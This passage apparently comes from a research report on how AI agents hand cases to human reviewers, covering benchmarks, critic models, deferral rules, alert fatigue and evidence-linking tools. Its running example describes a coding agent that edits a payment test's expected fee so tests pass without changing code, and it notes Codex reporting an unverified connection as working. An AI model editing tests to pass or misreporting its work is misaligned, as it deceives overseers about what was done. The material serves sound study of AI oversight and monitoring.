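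- **SpecGAP** tests for omitted requirements. The researchers deleted 484 requirements from the documents that describe software tasks and left the code as it was. The model has to find behaviour in the code that the document no longer mentions. In one illustration, the missing requirement is a rule for scoring unanswered questions, which can reverse the ranking of the systems under evaluation.
- **SilentSwap** tests for silent substitutions. The researchers made five changes to each program, 500 in all, that contradict its documentation but leave its existing tests passing. For example, a program that should count only exact matches might accept answers with a similar meaning. For each change, the researchers also wrote a special test that the original program passed and the altered one failed.
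- **FeedbackTrace** uses real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something. The model has to identify the decision that the user should have had a chance to confirm.

For the real sessions, the researchers wrote each correct answer in three sentences, which begin "The Agent", "This" and "The user should confirm whether". The format suits the payment case well:

> The agent changed the expected fee in the payment test from $2.90 to $3.20. This makes the test pass without any change to the payment code. The user should confirm whether the company's fee is now $3.20.

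Eight models worked first from the raw material and then from a version organised by software. For a session, the software groups each user request with the agent's actions and response. For code, it groups each result with the conditions and operations that produce it. The ranges below run from the weakest model to the strongest, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | What the score measures | Raw material | Organised material |
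| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpecGAP | Identifying the omitted requirements | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Locating the altered code | 0.26–0.56 | 0.41–0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace | Naming the decision the user objected to | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |

Organising the material helped most with locating altered code and least with real sessions. Models often misjudged evidence they had. When Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three models, the relevant evidence was in view in roughly three quarters of the failures on SpecGAP and SilentSwap, and in all of those on FeedbackTrace.

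A model can also list too much. In a separate test, half of the real sessions contained a decision worth reporting. With the organised material, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of those sessions but also 84% of the others. GLM-5.3 wrongly flagged only 16% of the others but caught just 54% of the sessions that mattered, so a reviewer could not rely on either model's list.

These scores probably understate what current systems can do, because Sun and colleagues ran the models with their reasoning turned off or set low. Language models also did much of the scoring, and the two used as judges sometimes differed considerably.

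The researchers also built their method into OpenAI's Codex and ran five research tasks once with it and once without. In one task, all four checks of a connection to an outside service passed only because the program reused a stored response. Codex reported that the connection worked when it ran without the added review, but with the review it told the user that nobody had verified a live connection. Five pairs of runs are too few to show how often this would happen, but the case closely resembles the payment test.

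### Errors between claims

Every claim on a list can be true while the conclusion is false. Suppose the company raised a card fee from $2.90 to $3.20 on 1 October, but only for foreign cards, and the agent changed the expected fee in a test that covers a domestic card. "The company raised a card fee to $3.20" and "the agent changed the expected fee to $3.20" are both true, but the edit is wrong. A reviewer who checks only those two claims will miss the error, because neither covers whether the increase applies to the card in the test.

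In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested language models on errors of this kind. They wrote claims about clinical trials, tables and charts in which the most prominent part agreed with the evidence but a less prominent part, such as a relationship between two findings, did not. All eight commercial models rejected these claims less often than ordinary false ones. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest drop, with its rejection rate on charts falling from 87.3% to 60.6%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 2.0 to 5.4 points, so stronger models may have less trouble.

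Telling a model to list the sub-claims first did not solve the problem. In tests on Gemini 3.0 Flash, listing them and then applying a strict rule made the model reject more claims overall, including true ones. Supplying the relevant facts separately did not consistently help the eight models, but they improved when the researchers also explained how the facts fit together. Although these results are about models, they suggest that a handoff should state an important relationship as a separate claim. The fee claim that passed all three tests does this by tying the amount to a domestic card and a date.

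Some splitting methods try to keep such connections. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a model identify the relationships in a sentence before dividing it, and then preserve them in the resulting claims, though this is not guaranteed to work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the evidence on splitting as mixed, because it adds noise as well as improving accuracy. None of the work it covers offers a criterion for when splitting a claim is sure to preserve its truth.

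The survey also points out that a true statement can mislead. In the payment case, "all tests pass" is true but misleading, and a reviewer who checks only that statement will not find the problem.

Arithmetic claims are easier to handle. The survey describes VeriFin, a system that compares financial claims with filed data and checks them with a mathematical solver. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. Software could similarly calculate the payment fee from a schedule, though someone would still have to confirm that it was the right schedule.

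### How small error rates compound

Splitting a case into more claims also creates more chances to make a mistake. If a reviewer judges each claim correctly with probability *p*, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of judging all *n* claims correctly is:

P(all correct) = pⁿ

A reviewer who is right about each claim 95% of the time gets all seven claims in a case right with probability 0.95⁷, or about 70%. With eleven claims, the figure falls to 57%. To get all seven right 95% of the time, the reviewer would have to be right about each claim 99.3% of the time.

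Mistakes are often not independent, because a misleading document or fatigue can cause errors on several claims at once. Errors then cluster in fewer cases, so the share of fully correct cases is higher than the formula gives.

The consequences also depend on how the reviewer combines the judgments. Suppose they reject a case if any claim appears false. With seven independent claims, they will reject about 30% of cases in which every claim is true. If exactly one claim is false, they will accept the case less than 4% of the time, because they would have to miss the false claim and judge the other six correctly. Under this rule, a long list mainly causes under-reliance.

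This is a good reason to leave out claims that could not change the decision, but not a reason to judge the case as a whole. The same questions would still be there, and the reviewer may not notice them.

### Critiques that point to one flaw

A second AI system can look for flaws in an output and produce a claim only where it finds one, instead of splitting the whole output into claims. OpenAI built an early system of this kind, CriticGPT, to help the people who rated ChatGPT's answers during training. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes its critiques as comments attached to quoted passages of the answer. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a permitted folder. CriticGPT quoted the line that compared the beginning of the file's path with the folder's name, and pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass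 the check. A reviewer can test that claim by running the program.

To train CriticGPT, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained the model to write critiques that people would rank highly. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than unaided contractors, who spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example.

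The model also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones, the usual trade-off between recall and precision. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete or edit them, they wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone and reported fewer false bugs than the model did alone. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), other trainers preferred the joint critiques to those of unassisted people more than 60% of the time.

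CriticGPT could also find problems in answers that a person had already approved. McAleese and colleagues ran it on training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without any critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

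CriticGPT worked on short answers and on errors that a comment could locate in one place. The researchers did not study bugs spread over many lines. In the payment case, a critic given only the edited test would have nothing obviously wrong to quote, because any error would be a mismatch between the test and the fee schedule.

Its successors can see more. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an automated reviewer that OpenAI trained to search a whole project and run its code. In their tests, giving a model this access led it to catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms. They also decided to favour precision over recall, because developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth showing when this quantity is positive, and the larger the better:

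P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment has a 50% chance of being right, takes 5 minutes to check, and wastes another 10 minutes if it is wrong. If the bug it reports would waste an hour, the expected benefit of including the comment is 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. If the bug would waste only 5 minutes, the expected benefit is 2.5 − 5 − 5 = −7.5 minutes, and the system should leave the comment out. The same reasoning applies to any claim in a handoff, although the cost of a wrong payment is harder to estimate.

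OpenAI's developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. On changes written entirely by Codex, the reviewer commented 36% of the time, and 46% of those comments led to an edit. These figures are only a rough guide to precision, because a developer may edit code to satisfy a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one that seems unimportant.

The reviewer and the coding agent also use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer caught known bugs more reliably in human-written code than in code written by Codex. They warn that teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety, when the reviewer may have missed a problem.

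## Triggering signals: why this case reached a person

A reviewer also needs to know why the system sent them this case. Without that information, someone who opens the payment session might search all 14 changed files for security holes and never look at the expected fee. The trigger points them to the part that looked wrong. It should also affect how suspicious they are, because some triggers usually indicate real problems and others are nearly always false alarms.

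### When a case is worth sending

A system should pass a case to a person if that reduces the expected loss by more than the review costs. Let *p* be the system's chance of deciding the case wrongly, *h* the person's chance of deciding it wrongly, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and *c* the cost of the review. If the system decides alone, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If the person decides, it is *h* × *L*, plus *c* for their time. Sending the case is worthwhile when:

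p × L > h × L + c

which is the same as:

(p − h) × L > c

Suppose the payment agent's edit has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer has a 5% chance of misjudging it. A wrong fee would cost the company $2,000, and the review costs $40. The expected benefit of review is (0.30 − 0.05) × $2,000 = $500, so the company should send the case to the reviewer. If a wrong fee cost only $100, the benefit would be $25 and the review would not be worth it.

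The idea goes back to 1957, when C. K. Chow described a classifier that could reject a case instead of labelling it. In the simplest form of this reject option, rejection has a fixed cost whatever happens to the case afterwards, which amounts to assuming that the person never errs. With *h* at zero, the system rejects a case when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ *L*. In the payment example, it would reject any case with more than a 2% chance of error.

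Later work, which Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) review in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, also accounted for the person's mistakes. In "learning to defer", which Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, the system uses past cases to learn which kinds of case people handle well and which it handles well itself. Mozannar and Sontag's standard version from 2020 defers whenever the person is at least as likely as the system to be right, which is the rule above if reviews are free. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) adds the expert's fee back in, so asking an expert is worthwhile only when the expected reduction in loss exceeds that fee.

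Engineers often use a simpler rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has an agent escalate if its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. This rule doesn't require an estimate of *h*, so the agent may send a hard case to someone who is no better at it.

Most of the research also treats *h* as fixed. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% by late morning. If tiredness raised the payment reviewer's chance of error from 5% to 29%, the benefit of review would fall from $500 to $20, and the company would do better to wait for someone fresh. Mou and colleagues built a system that adjusts to a person's recent record of right and wrong decisions. It outperformed standard methods,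 though only with simulated experts. It also needs someone to verify the decisions soon afterwards, but a wrong fee might go unnoticed for months.

The handoff changes *h*. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) analyses systems that can obtain advice to give to an expert. An expert who would otherwise be a poor choice can become the best one if the advice prevents enough errors to justify obtaining it. By the same logic, a handoff that makes reviewers faster and more accurate makes more cases worth sending to them.

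### Seven kinds of trigger

A system rarely has exact values for *p* or *L*, so it relies on signals that something may be wrong or that a mistake would have serious consequences.

| Trigger | What the reviewer learns | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low confidence | The system rated its own chance of error as high | Where the error is, and whether the rating is accurate |
| Broken rule | Which condition the case met | Whether there was a good reason |
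| Disagreement | Two systems reached different conclusions | Which one is right, if either |
| Unfamiliar case | Few past cases look like this one | Whether the unusual feature is harmful |
| High stakes | A mistake would be costly | Whether there is any sign of a mistake |
| Missing information | Which fact the system lacked | What else it lacked without noticing |
| Random sampling | Nothing about this case | Everything |

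Confidence thresholds are easy to set wrongly for agents that take many steps. If 1% of steps fall below the threshold and the steps are independent, the chance that a 340-step session contains at least one such step is 1 − 0.99³⁴⁰, or about 97%. Doubtful steps tend to cluster, so the real figure would be lower, but reviewers would still see far more than 1% of sessions. *LEASH* (2026), a method for passing tasks from a weak agent to a stronger one, avoids this by having the designer choose what share of tasks to escalate, then setting the threshold to match, using the most uncertain step in each past task.

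A broken rule is the easiest trigger to explain, because the reviewer can see what matched. Disagreement between models is harder to explain. In *When to Intervene?*, a study of agents' mistakes by Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), two language models separately marked the errors in each trace, and people checked every mark. Where the models disagreed, three researchers reviewed the whole trace again and decided together. Agreement between models is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks, because two models with the same blind spot will make the same mistake.

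Unfamiliarity matters most where normal activity is repetitive. A program that checks for updates may set off the same security alert every day, while newly installed malware may set off one that hasn't appeared before. But honest people also do new things, and a high-stakes trigger gives even less reason for suspicion. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that need to contact people, requires approval for irreversible actions such as transferring funds, however confident the agent is. A reviewer should know when high stakes were the only trigger, or they may look for a fault they have no reason to suspect.

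Triggers for missing information depend on the agent noticing the gap and asking. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withheld facts that agents needed for their tasks. Models that passed 75–89% of tasks with complete information passed only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. Claude models detected their uncertainty but did not act on it. Newer models may be better, but a company should not assume that an agent had everything it needed just because it asked nothing. The payment agent, for instance, found no fee schedule and changed the expected fee anyway.

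When agents do ask, they compete for the same people. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person. Each agent can search old records for a fact it needs, do work that doesn't depend on that fact, or submit a question. Giving agents more independent work can make them ask sooner, presumably because they have something else to do while they wait for an answer. That increases the demand on the person. Under CHAP, where agents declare why they abstain, a high abstention rate can also be a sign of missing tools or unclear policies.

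Random sampling doesn't help a reviewer judge the case at hand, but it can reveal problems that the other triggers miss. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues compared four years of network alerts at an American supercomputing centre with its records of successful attacks. Network alerts could not have detected 4 of the 11 attacks in that period, so better review of the alerts would not have helped with them.

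### Predicting that an agent will fail

Some monitors watch an agent while it works and call a person when the agent seems about to fail. In *Agentic Metacognition*, a supervising agent hands over a task when the first agent repeats the same action (for example, three identical tool calls), when it takes unusually long, or when the task seems too complex or ambiguous. The study reports that success rose from 75.78% of 512 runs without the monitor to 83.56% of 517 runs with it. That is about 40 more successes than the old rate would have produced, but the monitor handed over only three runs, one of which succeeded, so the handoffs can't explain the improvement. The unmonitored runs lasted about ten microseconds each, far too short for a language model to do anything, so they were presumably simulated.

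An error is also a poor sign that an agent needs help. Duan and colleagues found 1,403 errors in 1,259 traces, and the agents recovered from 725 of them without help. In one case, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure city into the browser's address bar, noticed one step later and soon returned to the airline's site. Agents recovered from 55% of errors in one set of browser and desktop tasks but only 33% in a set of web tasks, so a monitor tuned on one kind of work may not suit another. They also trained a method to predict recovery from the task's goal and up to five recent steps. It scored about 9% higher than the best alternative, a modest gain.

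Even a correct prediction doesn't guarantee that interrupting will help. Suppose an interruption rescues 30% of the runs that would have failed but spoils 5% of those that would have succeeded. If an agent normally succeeds 90% of the time, interrupting every run rescues 3% of all runs and spoils 4.5%. If it succeeds only half the time, interrupting rescues 15% and spoils 2.5%. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found this pattern in real agents. Interruptions consistently hurt agents that usually succeeded, and weaker agents gained only about 1 to 3 percentage points. The corrections in that study came from language models, and a person might give better ones. Still, letting the agent finish and reviewing the result is often safer when nothing irreversible is about to happen.

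### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions, 10 of which contain a serious problem. Its detector flags 90% of the bad sessions and 1% of the good ones.

| | Sessions | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Good | 9,990 | about 100 | about 9,890 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 109 | about 9,891 |

The precision is 9 ÷ 109, or about 8%, so eleven of every twelve flagged sessions are fine. The detector seems accurate, but there are so many good sessions that 1% of them far outnumber the bad ones. In general, if *b* is the share of cases that are bad:

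Precision = (recall × b) ÷ (recall × b + false-alarm rate × (1 − b))

Catching every bad session would raise the precision only to about 9%. Raising it to 50% would require cutting false alarms from 1% of good sessions to 0.09%. The same detector would have a precision of 91% if one session in ten were bad, so a vendor's precision figure from a test set full of bad cases is a poor guide to performance in ordinary use. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) credit Stefan Axelsson with formalising this problem for computer security in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*.

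A precision of 8% is about 80 times better than picking sessions at random. The deferral rule determines whether that is good enough. With the earlier costs, the expected benefit of reviewing a flagged session is (0.08 − 0.05) × $2,000 = $60, only $20 more than the $40 cost. This probably understates the benefit, because the simple rule assigns the same loss to every mistake, and wrongly rejecting an honest edit usually costs less than charging customers a wrong fee.

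The calculation also shows that random sampling can reveal when a detector misses a lot but can't prove that it misses nothing. If 300 randomly chosen unflagged sessions turn out to be fine, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all unflagged sessions are bad. But the sample would almost certainly not include the one bad session among the 9,891.

### Telling the reviewer the odds

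A reviewer who sees only the word "flagged" may assume the session is probably bad and reject honest work. Telling them that 9 of the last 109 flags were real problems corrects that impression, and telling them what triggered the flag lets them start with the suspicious change.

The same number can make reviewers careless. Someone who approves every flagged session without looking will be right 92% of the time and miss every problem the detector found. Some evidence suggests that people get worse at spotting problems when problems are rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which people judged simulated security alarms. Some practised on a set in which 52% of the alarms were real threats, and others on a set with 12%. On a later set with 32%, the people who had practised on the 12% set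 caught fewer threats and raised more false alarms than the others.

If low expectations had simply made participants more reluctant to report a threat, they should have raised fewer false alarms. They may instead have learned less because they had seen fewer real threats. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence of how reading a precision figure affects a reviewer. The figure seems worth including, provided the handoff also asks a specific question that the reviewer cannot answer from the figure alone, such as "Did the company's fee change on 1 October?"

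### What doctors do with frequent alerts

Hospitals have the longest record of people receiving mostly unhelpful alerts. Prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, but they can override the warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The rate can be higher for medication alerts in general. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that staff overrode 98% of the 850,672 alerts that one records system displayed in 2023.

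Overriding a bad alert is the right response, so a high override rate alone doesn't prove alert fatigue, in which excessive or irrelevant alerts lead staff to dismiss even the important ones. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that intensive care doctors override about 90% of interaction alerts, and that about 84% of those overrides appear appropriate. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, too wide a range to support any general conclusion about carelessness.

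Whether a doctor overrides an alert can depend a lot on what the doctor already knows. One alert warned that a patient's genes affect how they process certain painkillers. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 of these alerts, or 63%. They accepted 40% when the patient had a record of taking such painkillers before, and the published counts imply that they accepted 96% of the rest. Many doctors probably reasoned, perhaps wrongly, that a patient who had tolerated the drug before could take it again, which is different from ignoring the alert.

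*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure alert fatigue. It recommends looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A company could do the same with agent sessions by tracking over time how often reviewers catch real problems.

There are other signs of alert fatigue. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey in which 55% of doctors admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them and 81% said the volume overwhelmed them. The hospital then removed two types of alert, which together fired about 13,000 times a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. Those alerts apparently took up doctors’ attention without affecting their decisions.

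Removing weak alerts may also make the remaining ones more effective. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* describes a trial in which intensive care units displayed alerts only for high-risk combinations. Across 9,887 patients, staff gave 12–14% fewer of these combinations. Some units had used no interaction alerts before the trial, so part of the benefit may have come from having alerts at all. The result is still stronger evidence than a lower override rate, because it is based on the drugs patients received.

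Sorting alerts by severity strongly affects what staff do, but it is harder to tell whether it improves their decisions. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three levels of alert. The mandatory level stopped 96.91% of the prescriptions it flagged, the warning level 54.2% and the reminder level 0.99%. The hospital issued 52,146 reminders, which stopped 517 prescriptions. If staff don't read a system's lowest-level alerts, the system might as well log them instead.

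Better-explained alerts have mixed results. MedGuard, which flagged only 2.28% of prescriptions, suggested a diagnosis that might be missing from the patient's record. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, doctors accepted a suggestion for 56.55% of the flagged prescriptions, far more than is usual for drug alerts. But the study had no comparison group, and acceptance fell from 72% to 51% during the year. Adding a diagnosis may also be an easy way to justify a prescription without reconsidering it.

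### Security alerts and the cost of silencing them

The supercomputing centre that Yang, Chen and colleagues studied received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day and had a security team of nine. From 2020, software handled some of the alerts automatically. About 0.01% of alerts were connected to successful attacks, and at least 27% came from failed ones. Another 49% were benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matched an event, but the event had a legitimate explanation and an analyst had nothing to do. An agent that updates a test after a real fee change would produce the same kind of alert.

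Better rules can remove some of this work. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules create much more needless work when they detect a stand-in for the harmful behaviour, repeat the same alert without limit, or fail to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. A security centre that applied these lessons reduced its workload without losing coverage.

Combining signals also helps separate real alerts from false ones. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, ranked alerts by severity, rarity, irregular timing, the number of nearby alerts and how many different rules had fired. Across eight datasets, the chance that a real alert ranked above a false one averaged 0.92 with the combined ranking and 0.72 with severity alone, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most of the data came from test networks and no analysts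 took part, so the effect on fatigue is still an inference.

The usual alternative is to add exceptions to a noisy rule, and these tend to stay. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) traced nine years of changes to a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years. Among exceptions based on a file's path, an attacker could satisfy 64.1% just by choosing the right filename. The payment company would create a similar gap if it exempted sessions whose description mentions a fee update, because any agent that wrote those words would avoid review. Each exception should have an expiry date and depend on something the agent cannot write, such as a change in the official fee schedule.

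Analysts also work better when an alert comes with organised information. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues watched five junior analysts carry out 400 investigations and found that they often relied on assumptions and skipped relevant evidence. Another group, using a tool that supported their investigations, gathered more of the relevant information on critical alerts in fewer steps. That test involved only four analysts and 36 investigations, so the result is promising but tentative.

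### Recording what fired and where

A system can show the reviewer what triggered a review only if it records the trigger. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes a system that writes medication instructions for patients. Software compares each text with the prescription data and sends it for review if, for example, the dose differs or a safety warning is missing. The system records which signals triggered the review, which sections of the text they concern and what kind of specialist must resolve them. A wrong dose might go to a clinician and a hard-to-read paragraph to an accessibility specialist. Jerry and colleagues have not yet tested the design with users.

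For the payment test, the trigger could look like this:

| Item | Payment test |
| --- | --- |
| Rule that fired | An agent changed the expected value of an existing payment test and left the payment code unchanged |
| Where | The expected fee for a $100 domestic card payment, changed from $2.90 to $3.20 |
| Other signals | High stakes: the code sets what customers pay |
| Past precision | 9 of the last 109 sessions flagged by this rule had a real problem |
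| Still unknown | Whether the company's fee changed |

The precision figure usually comes from reviewers' own decisions, so if they approve bad sessions by mistake, the recorded precision falls and the next reviewer has even less reason to look closely. To correct for this, the company should have a second person recheck a random sample of the flagged sessions that reviewers approved.

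## Linked evidence: letting the reviewer check at the source

The trigger shows the reviewer where to look, but not whether the claim there is true. In the payment case, the reviewer has to judge whether the company's fee for a $100 domestic card payment was $3.20 on 1 October. Linked evidence lets them open the passage that confirms or refutes this instead of searching for it.

### When checking is cheaper than searching

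Let *s* be the time a reviewer needs to find the answer without help, *v* the time to check a linked passage, and *q* the chance that the passage settles the claim. If it doesn't, the reviewer has to search anyway. The expected time with the link is:

v + (1 − q) × s

This is less than *s* when:

v < q × s

Suppose finding the fee without a link takes 10 minutes, checking a link takes 1 minute, and 80% of links settle the claim. A reviewer who checks the link first, and searches only if it doesn't settle the claim, takes an average of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 minutes. If only 5% of links settled the claim, the average would be 10.5 minutes, and ignoring the links would be faster.

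Links save little time on some claims. For instance, a reviewer would have to repeat most of the search to check that a project contains no fee schedule. The formula also assumes that the reviewer notices when a passage fails to settle the claim. A reviewer who doesn't notice will finish sooner but may decide wrongly.

### Quotes before conclusions

Courts do a lot of work in which finding information is slow but checking it is fast. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) is set in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, where companies that buy unpaid debts sue the people who owe them. Only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases respond. When a defendant doesn't, the company can ask for a default judgment, which the court grants without hearing from the defendant.

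Since there is no opponent to point out mistakes, court staff have to find them. They review up to 30,000 of these requests a year and spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. The files average about 55 pages, and some are scanned images. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over, and that in 10% the court should have awarded less money.

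They built an assistant that works in six steps:

1. Split the case into seven legal requirements, each with smaller parts. For the date of the last payment, the complaint must state the date, a sworn declaration must contain evidence of it, and the company must have sued within four years of it.
2. Convert the filings into text and divide them by page.
3. For each part, retrieve the 4 or 10 pages that best match a prepared search query.
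4. Have a language model, GPT-4.1, extract the quotes and tables needed to judge that part.
5. Find each quote or table in the original filing and replace the model's copy with the actual text. Discard anything that the software cannot find.
6. Only then have the model write a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that cites the remaining quotes.

The reviewer sees the recommendation and the quotes, and can open the original page with the passage highlighted.

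The order of the steps matters because a model that writes its conclusion first may then select passages that seem to fit it. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Slobodkin and colleagues, in which selecting the evidence first led to fewer unsupported claims than writing the answer and its citations together.

The fifth step removes invented quotes with little effort, but it only proves that the words are in the file. In one example, the assistant quotes a sentence from the complaint that gives the date of the last payment. The quote is genuine but only shows what the company alleged, so the assistant checks separately for evidence in a sworn declaration.

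### Where the court assistant helped

The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Both groups received 80 minutes of training, the same checklist of requirements and the full case files, and they had up to ten minutes per case. The analysis covers 204 reviews in each group.

On average, students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. They also spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement.

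| Requirement | Accuracy without assistant | Accuracy with assistant | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 7% |
| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 30% |
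| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 24% |

The accuracy gains were statistically significant only for the first three requirements. For these, reviewers have to search many pages for particular facts, and a quote removes most of that work. The assistant saved little time on proof of agreement, probably because reviewers already knew where to find the contract or credit statement. Tracing the chain of owners takes reasoning as well as searching, so reviewers still have work to do after finding the documents.

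Most of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer valid cases. When unassisted students rejected a case over the debtor's address, they were right 34% of the time, compared with 57% for students with the assistant. Some unassisted students probably couldn't find the address in the file and assumed it was missing. Good evidence can therefore reduce unjustified rejections as well as unjustified approvals.

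Average accuracy can also hide a useful change. On the last requirement, it rose by only one point, but the published rates imply that students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 excessive requests, while students without it caught 11. Those with the assistant also wrongly rejected about five more valid requests. A court might accept that trade-off, since a clerk can look again at a rejected request, while a defendant who never responded is unlikely to challenge an excessive one.

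There is much less evidence about the most serious defects, those that should prevent a judgment altogether. Only 11 reviews in each group involved such a defect, and students with the assistant caught one more than students without it.

Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but in a few cases they accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that an unassisted student had judged correctly. This over-reliance appeared across the requirements, although it lowered accuracy less than following correct recommendations raised it.

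The trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the quotes, because students also saw the assistant's recommendations. The assistant alone was more accurate than unassisted students on all seven requirements, so students could have improved simply by accepting its answers. Students who used the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven, which suggests that they checked some of its work, but this difference may be due to chance. Isolating the effect of evidence requires a test in which reviewers see the evidence without the system's verdict. Google DeepMind has run such a test for fact-checking.

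Conditions in a real court would also differ. Staff have more experience than the students but only about four minutes per case, and the court has no standard checklist like the one in the study. The students were also much stricter than the court. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although six had a defect that should have prevented judgment. The assistant might therefore help court staff catch more defects than it helped the students catch. But it could also do harm if staff are too rushed to open the quotes and just follow its recommendations. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which should also show whether people check less as they get used to the assistant.

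### Highlights and summaries

In an earlier experiment, *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) compared two aids for reading legal documents, a one-sentence AI summary and AI highlighting in the text. They gave 206 law students three complaints and asked them questions about each. Some students saw the summary, some the highlighting, some both and some neither.

Highlighting reduced the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries changed neither speed nor quality, and students who had both were slower than those who had only highlighting.

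The summaries didn't help because they left out details that the questions asked about. One summary said that the defendant had wrongfully tried to collect a debt by giving the plaintiff false and misleading information. A question about the same complaint asked in which state the debt company had an address for service. The summary is accurate, but the student still has to go to the complaint for the answer. A handoff summary has the same limitation whenever the reviewer needs a detail that it leaves out.

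The reason highlighting helped is less clear. The shading marked words that had influenced the model's summary, but the researchers wrote their questions independently of the summary. In a parallel study, students spent the same share of their time on each part of the document with or without highlighting, so the highlighting did not simply direct them to the right section. The researchers also chose complaints whose AI summaries two attorneys considered good enough to publish, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a system highlights the wrong passages.

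### Evidence that the reviewer can operate

A quote works well for a document that stays the same, but AI agents often get their answers from web pages that they have searched, filtered and sorted. An ordinary link may open the page without those settings, so the reviewer has to recreate them.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a tool that rebuilds the page as the agent left it. In one example, a user wants the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The agent applies the student filter and sorts by price, but it searches in Highland Park instead of Detroit. The reviewer can see the wrong location on the rebuilt page and change it there, keeping the other settings.

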